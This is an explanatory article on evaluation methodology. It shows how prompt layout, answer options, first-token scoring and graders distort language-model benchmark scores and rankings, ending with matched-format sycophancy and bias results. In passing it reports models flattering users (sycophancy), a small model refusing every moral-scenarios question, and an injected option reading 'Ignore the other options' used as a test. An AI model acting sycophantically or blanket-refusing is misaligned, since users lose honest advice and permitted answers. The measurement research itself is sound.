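# Prompt scaffolds and answer formats as a confound in evaluations of instruction-tuned language models

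## How the text around a question enters a test score

Developers, regulators and researchers judge large language models largely by test scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or cases with a method for scoring the replies, and an evaluation is a run of a benchmark on a model. The questions may cover chemistry, law, social bias or medical advice. Along with each question, the evaluator sends the model instructions, a rule about the form of the answer, special markers that separate the user's words from the model's, and often a list of lettered options. Any of these can raise or lower the score without changing the model's knowledge or safety.

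### One question in four forms

LM Evaluation Harness' *Prompt Formats*, the documentation of a widely used program for running benchmarks, includes the question "What is the capital of France?" with the options Berlin, Madrid, Paris and London. One line in a settings file changes a question's layout. Here are four forms in which this question might reach a model.

| Form | What goes in with the question | What comes back | How it becomes a score |
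|---|---|---|---|
| Letter reply | Options A to D and "reply with one letter" | Generated text, ideally "C" | A program looks for a letter in the text |
| Letter probability | Options A to D, then "Answer:" | A probability for each letter | The most probable letter counts as the answer |
| Free text | Nothing, or a short instruction | A sentence or more | A judge decides whether the answer is right |
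| Agent scaffold | Instructions for several model calls | A reply assembled from those calls | A program or a judge scores the final reply |

In cloze scoring, the prompt lists no options, and the evaluator compares the probabilities of answers such as "Paris" and "Berlin" as continuations of the question. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, also describe a hybrid in which the prompt lists the options without letters and the evaluator scores the full text of each answer.

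An agent scaffold can change a question's format partway through. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested a scaffold that splits a task among several "worker" calls. The splitting step dropped the lettered options from most of the workers' prompts, so those workers answered an open question. A final call, which did have the options, then turned the workers' answers into a choice.

The *item content* is the question or case itself. The *prompt scaffold* is the instructions, option list, answer rule and layout that an evaluator puts around it. The *chat template* is the set of special tokens that mark system, user and assistant turns. The *output format* is the form the answer must take, such as one letter or free text, and the *scoring rule* turns that answer into points. Scoring free text also requires a *judge*, a person or second model that assigns the answer to a scoring category.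 An *agent scaffold* is a program that calls a model several times, splits tasks or adds tools. "Format" on its own refers to everything defined here except the item content.

The option list counts as scaffold because the question about France makes sense without it. The classification is awkward, though, because the list also contains the right answer, and a question that begins "Which of the following" is incomplete without it.

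### From the prompt to the first answer token

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. Given an exam question, the resulting base model may continue with another exam question. Instruction tuning turns the base model into an assistant by training it further on requests paired with suitable replies, normally laid out in a chat template. Developers usually then reward the replies that people or other models prefer. The template therefore affects what an evaluator observes. In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) used each model's template for safety prompts, reasoning that refusal is a property of the assistant's turn, but gave the same models multiple-choice questions as plain text ending in "Answer:". Templates can also be misconfigured.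 *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of public testing bodies, lists this among the faults that alter a model's behaviour in ways an overall score rarely reveals.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which turn each token of the prompt into a vector (a list of numbers) and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention block brings information from earlier positions into each position, and a feed-forward block then transforms each position separately. The network then converts each final vector into logits, one number per vocabulary entry, and a softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. As the programming blog Made of Bugs explains, the logits at the final input position predict what follows the prompt.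 To generate text, software picks a token from the resulting probabilities, appends it and runs the network again. Letter-probability scoring instead compares the values for A, B, C and D before any token is written.

The running vector at each position is the *residual stream*, a framing that goes back to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Layers read from it and add to it. In the notation of Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, which leaves out normalisation steps, layer $l$ updates the stream $x^l$ in two moves:

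$$x^{l,\text{mid}} = x^l + h^l_{\text{attn}}(x^l), \qquad x^{l+1} = x^{l,\text{mid}} + h^l_{\text{ffn}}(x^{l,\text{mid}})$$

The *decision token* is the last token of the prompt, and the network's internal state at that position determines the first answer token. In the letter-probability form, it is the colon after "Answer". This token is part of the scaffold or the template rather than the question, so attention has to carry whatever the network has computed about France to that position.

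Two tools for examining these vectors recur in the research on format. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, typically 16 to 128 times as wide as the original vector according to Zhang and colleagues:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_j a_j f_j$$

Each direction $f_j$ is an *SAE feature*, and $a_j$ is its strength on the current input. Training penalises the error in $\hat{x}$ and the total strength of the features, and the second penalty keeps most features at zero. The reconstruction is imperfect, so the features miss some of the model's state. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier trained to read a property, such as "this patient needs an ambulance", from the activations. Probes test what information is present in a hidden state (*Why Linear Interpretability Works*, 2026). A successful probe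 does not show that the model uses that information when it answers.

### Where format can act

Format can affect a test score when the model reads the question, chooses an answer, matches that answer to a symbol such as a letter, or writes it down, and when the evaluator scores the response. Separating these steps helps locate the cause of a format effect, though the model may not carry out the first four separately.

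The position of added text affects how the model reads the question. These models attend only to earlier tokens, so an instruction before the question can change the internal states at the question's tokens, while an option list after it cannot. Text after the question instead affects the states at its own tokens and at the decision token. An agent scaffold that rewrites or splits the question interferes more directly with how the model reads it.

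Listing the answer options also affects which answer the model gives. A model that would not have produced "Paris" unprompted may still reach it by rejecting Berlin, Madrid and London. Conversely, a list of four fixed recommendations leaves no room for "it depends on the blood pressure". The model must then link its chosen answer to the corresponding letter, a step called *symbol binding* that cloze scoring does not require. *Selection bias*, a tendency to choose an option for its letter or position rather than its content, can arise during symbol binding or in the choice itself.

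A model can give the right answer in the wrong format, as when it is told to give one letter and writes "The capital is Paris". In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 21.1% required specific output formats that can be hard for models to produce. A faulty scoring rule can also misclassify a well-formed reply. Abbas and colleagues found that a keyword detector missed refusals from one model family because that family used curly apostrophes, while the detector's phrases used straight ones.

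### When a format effect is a confound

A *format effect* is a change in score that occurs when an item's format changes but its content does not. The most direct way to look for one is to give the same model the same item in two formats, which together form a *matched-format pair*. The effect becomes a *format confound* when someone wrongly attributes it to the model's knowledge or safety.

The mistake is easiest to make when the format varies with the models being compared. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a benchmark of higher-level mathematics, scored open-weight models by the likelihood of each option and closed models by their generated text, since outsiders cannot see the closed models' probabilities. Any gap between the two groups therefore reflects both mathematical ability and the scoring method. The same problem arises when comparing a base model with its instruction-tuned successor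 on *Global PIQA* (2025), a commonsense benchmark that uses cloze scoring for base models and generated answers for tuned ones.

Giving every model the same format does not fully solve the problem, because a format may suit one model and hinder another. A statistician would call this an interaction and reserve "confounding" for cases where format and model vary together. But Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, called a single fixed format a potential confounding factor, because they found that whether a format helps one model is only weakly related to whether it helps another. The wider usage is convenient because both situations lead to the same false conclusion about which model is better.

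Repeated runs of an identical prompt average out random variation in a model's answers, but they don't remove a confound such as prompt format, whose effect recurs on every run. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on measurement theory for model-generated ratings, explains that agreement between runs supports generalisation only to the prompt and model that produced them. A hundred repetitions of one prompt can therefore give a very precise estimate of a score that would change under another prompt. *Brittlebench* (2026) accordingly separates item difficulty, prompt sensitivity and run-to-run variation in its analysis.

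Sometimes two formats test different abilities. Picking Paris from a list takes recognition, while producing it unaided takes recall. Each score may accurately measure its own *construct*, the ability a test sets out to measure. Gringras interprets the research on leaky answer options as evidence of a different construct rather than of added random noise. The format is a confound only if someone reports the recognition score as recall. I expect most disputes over multiple-choice tests to involve both a difference in construct and a confound.

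Format can also change what a model actually does. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) describes free-text replies that recommended the emergency room if blood pressure was above a certain reading, a same-day clinic if it was in a middle range, and a later review otherwise. A patient typing into a chat window would receive this conditional advice, but a test that forces the model to pick one letter hides it. Neither answer is a record of what the model does in the other format.

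### The score as a sum

An additive model makes the distinctions exact. Let $Y_{mifr}$ be the score of model $m$ on item $i$ in format $f$ on run $r$:

$$Y_{mifr} = \mu + M_m + I_i + F_f + (MI)_{mi} + (MF)_{mf} + (IF)_{if} + \varepsilon_{mifr}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, and every other term is a deviation from it. $M_m$ is the model effect, $I_i$ is the ease of the item, and $F_f$ is the amount by which a format raises or lowers every model's score. The paired terms are interactions. $(MI)_{mi}$ covers items that are unusually easy or hard for a particular model, $(IF)_{if}$ covers items that a particular format makes easier, and $(MF)_{mf}$ covers formats that suit a particular model. The last term contains run-to-run noise and any three-way interaction.

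*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) uses a fuller version with a term for sampling temperature, and treats each agent program as a prompt variant. The sum is an approximation, because a single answer is usually just right or wrong. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, recommends that evaluators state their statistical model openly. It also demonstrates generalised linear mixed models, which apply such a sum to a transformed probability.

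Now compare models A and B on the same items in one format. The item and format effects cancel, and apart from noise the gap is

$$\bar{Y}_{Af} - \bar{Y}_{Bf} = (M_A - M_B) + \left[(MF)_{Af} - (MF)_{Bf}\right]$$

Suppose two hypothetical models, Alder and Birch, average 70 and 66 percent across two answer formats. Their combined average is 4 points higher than overall when they answer with a letter and 4 points lower when they answer in free text. If the format affects both models equally, Alder leads by 4 points in both formats. Now suppose that answering with a letter also raises Alder's score by 3 points and lowers Birch's by 3, and that free text does the opposite. Alder then leads 77 to 67 with letters but trails 63 to 65 in free text.

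| | Letter reply | Free text | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder, uniform shift | 74 | 66 | 70 |
| Birch, uniform shift | 70 | 62 | 66 |
| Alder, with interaction | 77 | 63 | 70 |
| Birch, with interaction | 67 | 65 | 66 |

The averages are unchanged, but Alder now leads by 10 points on letters and trails by 2 in free text. The ranking reverses because the interaction takes 6 points off Alder's free-text lead, which is more than its average lead of 4 points. Such reversals occur in practice. Qian and colleagues compared two set-ups that differed in answer format, among other things, and found that they ranked six small models in largely opposite orders.

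Scoring errors work similarly. Abbas and colleagues show that a detector with the same error rates on both sides of a comparison can shrink a true difference but cannot create or reverse one, provided it does better than chance. Suppose Alder refuses 80% of harmful requests and Birch 60%, and a detector catches 90% of refusals while wrongly flagging 10% of other replies. The measured refusal rates are then 74% for Alder and 58% for Birch, so the gap is smaller but Alder still ranks higher. If the detector catches only 60% of Alder's refusals because they contain an unusual apostrophe, Alder's measured rate falls to 50%, and it looks less safe than Birch even though it refuses more harmful requests.

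More questions do not solve this. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, derived the limit for benchmarks that rely on a model as judge, where the interaction between system and judge shrinks only with more judges. The same algebra applies with formats in place of judges. If $\sigma^2_M$ is the variance of the model effects and $\sigma^2_{MF}$ that of the model-by-format interaction, the reliability of a one-format test cannot exceed

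$$\frac{\sigma^2_M}{\sigma^2_M + \sigma^2_{MF}}$$

however many items it contains. With equal variances the ceiling is one half. Adding formats raises it, but only if the formats are acceptable substitutes for one another. Messing requires prompt variants to share an answer format before their scores go into one average, and treats a change of output format as a separate factor in the design, because it may alter how the answer is parsed or even what the test measures.

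## Experiments that change layout, wording and answer options

It is easiest to judge whether two formats are acceptable substitutes when they differ only in layout. Adding a colon after "Answer" does not make a chemistry question harder, so any resulting change in score is a format effect. Sclar and colleagues ran the best-known experiment based on this idea in 2023. The models they tested are now several generations old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest, but later studies still measure the effect in much the same way.

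### The search for the best and worst layout

Sclar and colleagues wrote a small grammar for prompts in which each field has a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for the text. The grammar changes the descriptor's capitals, swaps the separator and spacing for others in common use, and numbers lists with letters, digits or Roman numerals, but it never changes the words. In a task that involved sorting short passages by the kind of stereotype they contained, LLaMA-2-7B, a small open model from Meta, got 4.3% right with colons after the words "passage" and "answer", and 82.6% right without them.

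For a set of layouts $p_1, \ldots, p_n$ and a dataset $D$ on which layout $p_i$ gives accuracy $m(p_i, D)$, the spread is

$$\text{spread} = \max_i m(p_i, D) - \min_i m(p_i, D)$$

Running every layout on every question would take too much computation, so the search tests layouts selectively. It keeps an estimate of each layout's accuracy and of how uncertain that estimate is. Before each small batch of questions, it draws a random value from each layout's range of plausible accuracies, then runs the batch on the layout with the highest draw. Most tests therefore go to layouts that look good or that the search has barely tried. The search uses half its budget to find the best layout and half to find the worst.

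Across 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, with ten random layouts each, the median spread between the best and worst layouts was 7.5 points. The best-known result is a spread of 76 points on LLaMA-2-13B. For GPT-3.5, a search over 320 layouts gave a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. Adding layouts can widen a spread but cannot narrow it, so spreads are comparable only between searches of similar size.

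Comparisons between models were unstable too, because a layout that helped one model often did not help another. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points in one layout, the other model led by at least two points in a second layout 14% of the time. Both results were statistically significant in three quarters of those reversals, so a researcher who tested only one layout would have had good grounds for a false conclusion. The better layout was also unpredictable. When the researchers made two small changes in a row, accuracy rose both times or fell both times in about a third of cases, as would be expected by chance.

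### Layout effects on newer models

*Brittlebench* tests two commercial models from 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, and open models from the Qwen 3 and Llama 3 families. The researchers altered the prompts of six multiple-choice benchmarks in four ways: padding the prompt with stray spaces, quotation marks or line breaks; adding context such as a persona or an emotional phrase; having another model paraphrase the question; and introducing typos and spacing errors. The table gives the loss in percentage points under the worst variant of each kind, averaged over the six benchmarks.

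| Model | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase | Typos and spacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 9.3 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 7.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 7.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 | 9.4 |

The researchers' conclusion that the best commercial models are about as sensitive as smaller open ones holds for typos, but typos alter the item content itself. Under padding, the only purely typographic change of the four, the commercial models lost less than two points while the smallest Llama lost more than twenty. On this evidence, stray characters no longer matter much for strong models. Wording still matters for GPT-5, though its losses might be smaller if evaluators let it reason at length.

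*Brittlebench* also divides the variance in a model's right and wrong answers. With $Y$ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $D$ for the item and $P$ for the prompt variant,

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathrm{Var}_D\left(\mathbb{E}_P[Y \mid D]\right) + \mathbb{E}_D\left[\mathrm{Var}_P(Y \mid D)\right]$$

The first part of the variance comes from questions that are consistently easy or hard for the model. The second comes from questions that it gets right under some prompts and wrong under others, and makes up roughly half the total for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. Each prompt ran only once, so the second part also includes ordinary run-to-run variation and is an upper bound on the effect of the prompts. These shares also don't show the absolute amount of variance, which depends on the model's accuracy. A model that is right 90% of the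 time has a total variance of 0.09, and a quarter of that is about 0.02. At 60% accuracy, the total is 0.24 and half of it is 0.12, about five times as much.

Rankings were less stable than the strong models' scores suggest. A single alteration changed the order of the six open models in 63% of cases. Some of these changes must be swaps between models with similar scores, but padding prompts with quotation marks or line breaks lowered the rank correlation with the original order to between 0.63 and 0.67.

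The size of the effect also depends on the task. In *FIN-bench-v2* (2025), a set of Finnish-language tests, different prompts for the same task often gave similar scores. On one multiple-choice reading task, however, the average score across all models ranged from about 0.37 to 0.57 depending on the prompt. Moving whole blocks of text can lower accuracy more than changing punctuation. In one test in *Mind the Gap* (2025), putting the answer options before the question instead of after it lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 61.5% to 44.5%. A likely reason is that the model then has to process the options without any information about the question.

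Invisible characters may also change a model's choice. *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* describes an experiment in which recent models chose between two flights, with zero-width spaces or blank lines added to the prompt. Four zero-width spaces raised the probability that Muse Glimmer would pick the cheaper flight from 44% to 53%, making that flight its more likely choice. Five blank lines lowered the same probability for Gemma 4 12B from 92% to 59%. The cheaper flight was still its more likely choice, so an evaluator who recorded only the chosen flight would have missed the change. The flight question has no right answer, though, and a model's choice is easy to reverse when it starts close to even odds. Answers to exam questions should be more stable when the model is confident.

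### Letters, positions and a single space

An option list can also introduce selection bias, where a model favors particular answer letters. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested 20 models for this in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*. In one experiment, they moved every correct answer to the same letter. On MMLU, a large set of exam questions from 57 subjects, LLaMA-30B scored 53.1% with the answers in their original places, 68.2% when the correct answer was always A and 41.2% when it was always D. GPT-3.5 led LLaMA-30B by 14 points in the original order but trailed it by 3 when every correct answer was A.

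In an ordinary list, B is always the second option, so a preference for B could be a preference for the letter or for second place. To separate the two, Zheng and colleagues calculated how often a model was right when each letter was the correct answer, and used the standard deviation across letters as their measure of bias. An unbiased model would score near zero. GPT-3.5 scored 5.5 on MMLU. When the researchers shuffled the letters, so that B might label the first or the last option, the score was still 5.1. When they removed the letters and had the model write out its chosen option, the score fell to 1.0.

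They concluded that the main cause is a preference for particular letter tokens. The more common view, which they attribute to Pezeshkpour and Hruschka among others, is that models favour certain positions in the list. The shuffling result is better evidence for their conclusion than the result of removing the letters. Removing them also changed what the model had to write and how the evaluators scored it, so the fall to 1.0 may have more than one cause. Position still affected some models, but with no regular pattern. Telling GPT-3.5 that the options were in random order did not help, and asking it to reason first helped only slightly. Evaluators can instead estimate a model's letter preference and correct for it.

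The letter bias differs from model to model. LLaMA-30B chose A too often and D too rarely, while GPT-3.5 leaned towards C. A benchmark in which some letters are correct more often than others would therefore distort comparisons by favouring one of these models for reasons unrelated to ability.

An even smaller choice is how to handle the space between "Answer:" and the letter. A tokeniser normally joins a space to the character that follows it, so " D" and "D" are different tokens. An evaluator can end the prompt at the colon and compare the probabilities of " A", " B", " C" and " D", or put the space in the prompt and compare the bare letters. Published studies and evaluation programs use both methods. *Mind the Gap* compared them on 15 models and found that joining the space to the letter gave higher accuracy on MMLU every time, usually by less than three points. The largest gain on any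 benchmark was over 11 points, for Qwen 2.5 72B on HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage.

Even small differences changed the ranking of the top models. On MMLU, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct led Qwen 2.5 72B by 82.3% to 81.9% with the bare letter, but trailed it by 82.6% to 83.2% with the space attached. When Llama 3.1 8B reasoned step by step before answering, the choice of token no longer significantly affected its accuracy, because by then the model has usually stated its answer in words.

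### Answers that do not need the question

An option list can also contain clues to the answer. As exam writers know, the longest or most carefully qualified option is often the right one, and a model trained on many exams could have learned such patterns.

Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2025), in *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?*, tested this with questions about a fictional organ, the "Glianorex", for which a physician had invented an anatomy, hormones and diseases. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet expanded the physician's notes into textbooks, then wrote 488 four-option questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. The models tested had not seen the textbooks, yet they averaged 64%. Two physicians who had not seen them either each scored 27% on a sample of 100 questions, about what guessing would give.

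Models can do well on such questions without the relevant knowledge. Ordinary medical exams may not give away their answers to the same degree, because language models wrote both the right and wrong answers to these questions. A model may find clues in another model's text more easily than a physician does.

Real exam questions avoid the problem of machine-written distractors. *ReMedQA* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026) used questions from three established medical benchmarks and found that some models still exceeded 50% accuracy with the question hidden, twice the rate expected from guessing. However, these option lists may have been in the models' training data. Memorization cannot explain the results for the invented organ, so the two studies together make a stronger case than either alone.

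*ReMedQA* also tested models on seven forms of each question, including one with Roman numerals instead of letters, one with no labels, and one that was open-ended. GPT-5-mini scored about 90% on the standard questions but got all seven forms right for only 58% of them. That gap overstates the effect of format, because requiring all seven answers to be right lowers the score quickly even when each form is easy. At 90% accuracy, seven independent attempts would all succeed only 48% of the time. Two of the forms also changed the task. One required the model to pick out the three wrong options, and the other replaced the correct answer with "None of the provided options".

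Cho, So and Lee (2025), in *Choices Speak Louder than Questions*, tried to measure how much of each decision comes from the options. They scored every option twice, once with the question and once with a blank in its place. They attributed the blank-question score to the options and the rest of the full score to the question. They called a decision choice-sensitive if the options contributed more than the question did to the gap between the model's two top-scoring options. Between 20% and 60% of decisions were choice-sensitive, with the highest rates in cloze scoring, where the prompt doesn't list the options. Instruction-tuned models had lower rates than their base versions in all but one comparison.

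A decision is choice-sensitive when the options supply more than half of the final margin. The question may have supplied the rest, so these figures are not the share of answers for which the question was irrelevant. Choice-sensitive decisions are also not usually wrong in the lettered format. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on MMLU, about 24% of decisions were choice-sensitive, and 60% of those were correct, compared with 70% of the others. In cloze scoring, only 31% of the choice-sensitive decisions were correct.

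As a remedy Cho and colleagues propose the *Normalized Probability Shift by the Question*, or NPSQ. For a question $Q$, options $C$ and a particular answer $x$,

$$\text{NPSQ}(Q, C, x) = \frac{\log P(x \mid Q, C) - \log P(x \mid C)}{-\log P(x \mid C)}$$

The numerator is the rise in the answer's log-probability when the question is added. The denominator is the largest rise possible, since a probability cannot exceed 1. Suppose the model gives option A a probability of 0.50 without the question and 0.60 with it, while option B goes from 0.10 to 0.35. Ordinary scoring picks A. NPSQ scores A at 0.26 and B at 0.54, so it picks B, whose log-probability rose by a larger share of the possible rise.

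To test the measure, the researchers replaced one wrong option with "Hello, everyone." Under cloze scoring on HellaSwag, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct selected the greeting 93% of the time, because very common phrases have a high probability. Under NPSQ, it selected the greeting less than 0.2% of the time. The improvement was smaller with lettered options. On MMLU, the model selected an option that read "Ignore the other options. The best answer is X" 27% of the time under ordinary scoring and 10% under NPSQ. This last test is a little unfair to an instruction-tuned model, because its training rewards following instructions in the text.

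However, NPSQ discounts anything that made an option likely before the question was shown, including real knowledge. If three of four options are absurd on any reading, a competent person would favour the fourth before seeing the question, but NPSQ excludes that knowledge from the score. It is better suited to finding out how far a benchmark depends on its options than to replacing accuracy.

### The first token and the written answer

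Letter-probability scoring assumes that the model would go on to choose the most probable letter. This is reasonable for a base model that has just read "Answer:", but an instruction-tuned model may begin with "Sure" or a refusal instead. Suppose "Sure" has a probability of 90%, C has 4% and A has 3%. The evaluator compares only these improbable letters and records C, even though the model might have written "Sure, the correct answer is A" if allowed to continue.

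Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared first-token answers with written answers for six instruction-tuned models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families. They generated full replies and used a trained classifier to identify the option chosen in each. Even when the prompt instructed the models to give a single letter, the smallest Llama 2 model's first-token and written answers differed on 51% of MMLU questions. Its accuracy was 41.0% by written answer and 34.9% by first token. For Mixtral, a stronger model, the two answers differed on 9% of questions and the accuracies were almost equal.

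Refusals were one cause of the difference between written and first-token results. The smallest Llama 2 model refused every question in MMLU's "moral scenarios" section, so its written responses scored zero there, while the first-token method still recorded answer letters. Which result is right depends on whether the evaluator wants to measure what the model could answer or what a user would receive.

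An example in the prompt also affected the recorded answers. On survey questions about public issues, Wang and colleagues gave the models a dummy question ending in "Answer: C". The first-token method then recorded C for about 85% of the largest Llama 2 model's answers, up from 32% when the prompt only told it to start with a letter. The model's written answers were spread much more evenly across the options.

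Written answers were also more robust to shuffling the options in five of the six models. *Look at the Text* (2024) likewise found them more robust than first-token probabilities. Some of the letter bias in earlier studies may therefore come from the scoring method. But written answers still varied with the order of the options, and for Mixtral they varied more than first-token answers.

### Base models against their instruction-tuned versions

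These problems make it hard to say how instruction tuning affects a model's ability. Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, compared the two kinds of model on mathematics and medical calculation. They gave each model twenty attempts at a problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was right.

On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the base version of Llama 3 70B beat the tuned version by 32.7 points when the prompt contained no worked examples. With eight worked examples, the gap was 3.9 points (95.4% to 91.5%). The examples probably changed how the tuned model set out its work, or how often a correct answer appeared where the scoring program checked for it. It is unlikely that the model couldn't do the arithmetic without the examples and learned it from just eight of them.

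The measured gap between tuned and base models also depended on the grading program. On a harder set of mathematics problems, the tuned version of Qwen 3 14B scored 10.8 points below its base version under a standard answer-matching program, but 0.8 points below under a program that checks whether two mathematical expressions are equivalent. For Kimi K2, a very large open model, the tuned version was ahead under one program and the base version under the other, by less than half a point in each case.

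The study supports the claim that the sign and size of the gap between base and tuned models depend on the examples in the prompt and on the grader, which is enough to undermine a claim based on a single set-up. It does not establish that base models reason better. For the base models, the researchers started each of the twenty attempts from a different likely first token, while for the tuned models they drew ordinary random samples. The first method makes the attempts more varied, which is an advantage when the score needs only one success in twenty. The medical results also need checking, since two different base models have identical scores in six of the seven categories.

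### How much of the sensitivity comes from grading

Several of these results suggest that the problem lies in the scoring rather than the model. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument more generally. Instruction tuning exposes models to thousands of differently worded tasks, so a reworded instruction is unlikely to confuse them, but it does change the form of their replies. A program that looks for an exact string, or compares the probabilities of fixed options, then marks good answers wrong.

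To test this, they wrote 12 prompt templates and ran seven models on six benchmarks. They scored the answers first by the usual automatic methods and then with a second model as judge, which received the question, the correct answer and the reply. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2 9B scored between 25% and 90% under the automatic method, depending on the template. The standard deviation across templates was 28 points with the automatic method and half a point with the judge. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points for the judge's scores, which must be a misprint, because twelve scores with that standard deviation can differ by at most about 2.5 points.) The judge also made the ranking of the four open models far more stable, raising the average correlation between templates from 0.30 to 0.92.

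Human annotators largely agreed with the judge model's verdicts, and a different judge model gave nearly the same results on ARC-Challenge, so the case does not depend on trusting one judge. On a mathematics benchmark where the automatic grader already recognised equivalent expressions, scores were as stable as under the judge, which suggests that a careful rule-based grader works as well.

Mehta (2026), in *Format Sensitivity Index*, reached a similar conclusion with a different method. The study tested four older models on seven question sets, using five "wrappers" that asked for a plain answer, a structured one, or some reasoning followed by an answer. The gap between the best and worst wrapper, averaged over the question sets, was 76 points for Phi-4, a Microsoft model, and 2 points for Qwen 2.5 72B. Phi-4 did worst with a wrapper that required JSON, a machine-readable data format, with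 no other markup. Phi-4 began 85% of its replies with the marks that set off a block of code. The scoring program could extract an answer from fewer than 3% of the replies, and measured accuracy was 0.7%.

Mehta then regressed accuracy on the share of readable replies, controlling for model, task and wrapper, and found a strong relationship. Part of that relationship is built in, because the scoring rule counted every unreadable reply as wrong. The study also cut replies off after 24 tokens, which left little room for reasoning in the wrapper that asked for it. Even so, Phi-4's score of 0.7% is not a plausible estimate of what that model knows.

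The largest score spreads in this literature are therefore weak evidence about models' knowledge, including many of those reported by Sclar and colleagues, who scored most of their results by comparing option probabilities. The spreads are still a reason for caution about published scores, because a leaderboard that uses a brittle scorer inherits its errors, whatever their cause. Researchers disagree about what the variation reveals about the models themselves, and several results on that question hold up when answers are graded better.

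The first result comes from the annotators whom Hua and colleagues recruited to support their use of the judge. On a sample of graduate-level science questions from the GPQA benchmark, Gemma 2's answers received the same verdict under all 12 templates for only 52% of questions. For the other 48%, rewording the instruction changed a right answer to a wrong one, or the reverse, at least once. The model always chose its most probable token, so random sampling did not cause these changes. Gains on some questions can offset losses on others, so average accuracy can stay level while individual answers change. That is enough for someone who needs only the average, but a stable average doesn't show whether the model can answer a particular question, or whether a hazardous answer under one template would persist under another.

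Rankings on hard questions also remain unsettled. For the four open models scored both ways, the GPQA correlation rises only from 0.15 with automatic scoring to 0.50 with the judge. The reported correlation of 0.90 with the judge also includes three commercial models, which score well above the rest on ARC-Challenge and so make the order easier to preserve.

The objection does not apply to some other findings. The 12 templates changed the instructions and labels but not the options, so they could not test whether models exploit the options. Better grading cannot explain how a model picks the right option for a question it has not seen. A better judge also would not obviously account for the 5.7 points GPT-5 lost on paraphrased questions in *Brittlebench*, since paraphrasing a question does not change the required answer format. That figure somewhat exaggerates the loss because it takes the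 worst of three kinds of paraphrase, and Claude Opus 4.5 lost almost nothing on the same test.

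## Safety and hazardous-knowledge tests given in two formats

Most popular safety benchmarks are multiple-choice, but users type questions and read written replies. Developers who report bias or honesty scores from multiple-choice tests assume the scores carry over to free text. Gringras tested that assumption with matched-format pairs in the October 2026 version of *Safety Under Scaffolding*.

### The same items with and without options

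The experiment used 220 items from five sources. Seventy test sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. In each, a user gives personal background and asks for the model's opinion, and the model passes if it does not simply side with the user. Another 60 come from BBQ, a bias benchmark that uses short passages about people from different social groups. Some passages contain too little information to answer the question, and the correct response is to say so. Thirty more come from TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions. The other 50 items from MMLU and 10 factual questions about AI systems are controls that do not test safety.

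Five models, all in their February 2026 versions, answered every item both with lettered options and as an open question. They did this once in a single call and once through a simple agent scaffold, in which three calls each saw the whole question and a fourth combined their answers. This produced 4,400 records. The scaffold made little difference here. With lettered options, 772 of 1,100 answers were safe or correct either way, and with open questions the counts were 843 and 837. The table therefore pools the single-call and scaffold results.

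| Source | With letters | Free text | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| AI factual recall | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

In free text, the models looked safer on all three safety benchmarks and less knowledgeable on MMLU. The AI factual recall test had only ten items, and its result is not significant. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −16 to +15 points, which is compatible with no format effect or a large one in either direction.

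The average for sycophancy hides wide differences between models.

| Model | With letters | Free text | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1% | 60.0% | +2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.1% | 75.0% | +32.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 32.1% | 48.6% | +16.4 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 22.1% | 53.6% | +31.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.0% | 29.3% | +14.3 |

GPT-5.2 leads Opus by 15 points when answering with letters and trails it by 15 when answering in free text. This is the same interaction as in the Alder and Birch example, but larger and in real models. A buyer looking for the least sycophantic model would choose differently depending on which column the developer published.

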